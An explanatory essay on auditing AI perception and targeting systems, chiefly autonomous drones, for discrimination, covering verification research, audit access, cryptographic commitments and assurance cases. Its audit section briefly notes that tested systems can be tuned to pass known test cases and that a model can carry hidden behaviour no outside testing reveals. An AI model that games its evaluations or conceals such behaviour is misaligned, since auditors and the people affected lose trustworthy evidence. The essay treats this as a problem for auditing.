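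The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the limit and the confidence level. It trains an adversary to exploit the representation and measures the adversary's success on held-out data. If the evidence doesn't support the chosen limit, the method returns "no solution found". Anyone approving a weapon should also be able to give that answer. On three tabular datasets, the method's limits were tighter than FARE's. However, the guarantee assumes an optimal adversary and doesn't cover changes in the population.

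Proofs about machines with cameras are improving, but they don't yet address fairness. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that uses a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale camera to brake for a stationary obstacle. They replaced the camera with an image generator and divided the possible speeds and distances into 10,000 cells. After 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors, they proved the car safe in 6,536 cells and found failures in the other 3,464.

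Their guarantee covers the generated images and has no formal connection to what a real camera records. Attention-based perception networks, which include most vision-language models, are also still harder to verify. In about ten hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a conventional image network but only 55 with an attention network of similar size. Adding a pedestrian's clothing to the conditions that the generator varies might extend the method, but the generator would then need a trustworthy model of clothing.

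### What auditors need to see

Auditors with black-box access can't see inside a system, but they can send it inputs and read its outputs, which is enough for a counterfactual test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system with less risk than stronger access.

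Outside testing is not enough to establish all five claims. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors choose those that seem relevant and may miss rare failures. Auditors who test only from outside also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test can correct the system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of outside testing would reveal.

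White-box access lets auditors search for failures using the model's internal numbers, which is more efficient than guessing inputs. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the code, the training data and the developer's own test results. The training data could be especially useful for finding proxies. An auditor who saw that one garment appeared mostly in the "threat" images would know to test that garment first.

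Armed forces have good reasons to refuse such access. An enemy who knew a target profile could avoid matching it or make civilians match it. Casper and colleagues describe secure sites and software that let auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy it. Reviewers with security clearance could work this way. Their review could protect civilians, but it might not reassure the public or other governments, who would have to take the reviewers' word for the result.

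### Is the tested system the one in use?

A cryptographic commitment, a published code that ties the developer to one model without revealing it, can help show that protected attributes are excluded. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how a company can later prove that an answer came from the model the auditor approved. They also show that the developer must not see the test data beforehand, because a model can score over 99% on data its developer already knew and less than 30% on new data.

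The commitment should cover the threshold, the target profile, any text prompts and the software that prepares the images, as well as the model, because each can change who gets selected. British police reversed their correction for biased face searches by changing only the threshold. Verification tools can work directly on the model file that a machine will run, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) notes that the standard file format has no formal definition of what its contents mean. A verifier and a drone might therefore interpret the same file slightly differently.

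Updates are a bigger practical problem. After a system is retrained, its earlier test results are only a reason to expect similar ones. Developers can rerun automated image tests overnight, but they can't stage 30,000 trials with volunteers every month, and each new audit needs new data. They might reasonably update a car often, because each version may prevent crashes, but every update to a weapon that selects people would remove most of the evidence that it doesn't discriminate.

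### A drone that may attack only armoured vehicles

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, the developer of a drone that may attack only armoured vehicles might claim that nobody's religion, ethnicity or dress affects what it attacks.

Reviewers first inspect the code that releases the weapon. It accepts only detections labelled "armoured vehicle", and operators can't add categories or type descriptions. No rule or output concerns the attributes of people, and a person on foot isn't an eligible target.

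The detector could still misidentify something else as a tank, so the testers show it 30,000 independent scenes with people but no armoured vehicles. If it selects nothing, the rate of such errors in similar scenes is probably below 1 in 10,000. The testers do the same with buses, tractors and lorries, including some with religious flags or decorations, because a type of vehicle can also be a proxy for a community. They can score all these trials because they know which vehicles are tanks. They also change the clothes of people standing near a real tank and check that this doesn't change what the drone targets. The drone cannot arm if its software or settings differ from the approved version.

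This is a fairly strong case, with some gaps. A new region may have unfamiliar farm machinery, so the testers would have to add local vehicles to the tests. That is easier than sampling how a whole population dresses and behaves. A commander could also send the drone only to districts where one community lives. And if the drone is supposed to hold its fire when civilians are near the tank, a detector that missed people in robes or wheelchairs would put those people in more danger.

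The case also depends on keeping the category narrow. If the military added pickup trucks, which both fighters and farmers drive, the drone would have to judge who was inside.

### A drone that may attack people

Now suppose that the drone may attack fighters on foot who wear no uniform. The same argument gives a different result:

| Step | Armoured vehicles only | Fighters without uniforms |
|---|---|---|
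| No rule names the attribute | Holds | Can hold |
| No output reports it | Holds | Can hold, but a "fighter" score may combine clues to religion or ethnicity |
| Changing it makes little difference | Testers can check | Testers can check some garments, but any acceptable margin permits deaths |
| No proxy does its work | Mostly holds, because testers know which vehicles are tanks | Fails, because appearance and behaviour are the main evidence |
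| The tested system is the one in use | Holds if the software is locked | The software check holds, but a new town needs new evidence |

The proxy step fails, though testers can measure part of the problem. They can ask civilian volunteers from each group to walk past the drone and count how many it selects. But a drone that selected nobody would pass this test, so testers must also show that it recognises fighters for good reasons. For that they would need reliable examples of fighters and civilians who look alike where the drone will operate. Neither scripted actors nor strike records can be trusted to provide them. Without such examples, nobody can show that a rifle, a robe or a route to a shrine belongs in the profile.

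The margin is a problem even for a garment that testers can study thoroughly. If wearing a robe caused the drone to attack 1 person in 10,000 whom it would not otherwise have attacked, it would attack about ten of every 100,000 people it observed in robes because of their clothes. More trials can lower the upper bound, but no finite number of trials can bring it to zero.

Limiting the drone to soldiers in a known uniform, on a front line without civilians, would fix many of the argument's weaknesses, because testers can check who is wearing the uniform. The drone would still have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The evidence would also no longer apply if civilians returned or the enemy stopped wearing uniforms.

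### Restricting the targets or testing more

The case for restricting weapons so that they can't select people is that reviewers can check them without a complete list of groups and proxies, or data on people's religion.

The case for more testing is that restrictions have drawbacks. An army that gives up drones that attack people may send its own soldiers instead, and their mistakes may be just as biased. The enemy may also respond by leaving its vehicles and moving on foot. A software restriction is only as reliable as the people who control the updates, since the same camera and detector could usually find people too. Models that recommend targets to a human would need testing anyway.

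For a weapon, these drawbacks don't seem to outweigh the main difficulty, that testers can't establish who is a fighter from the information the drone will have. More trials would measure the drone's responses more precisely but wouldn't solve that problem. Testing is better suited to checking that a restriction works, as with the armoured vehicles.

A self-driving car is different because it has to respond to people, so its maker can't limit it to detecting vehicles. But testers know whether a pedestrian is in front of the car, and they can compare how reliably it brakes for people wearing different kinds of clothing. More testing would therefore produce useful evidence, even if nobody can test every combination.

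A guard robot's designers could also restrict the information it uses to decide whom to report. It could use its camera only to detect that someone is there, then report anyone who doesn't carry a valid electronic badge. An auditor could inspect that rule directly. The auditor would still have to check whether the robot detects everyone equally well, whether the badge reader works through all kinds of clothing, and whether the employer issues badges fairly.
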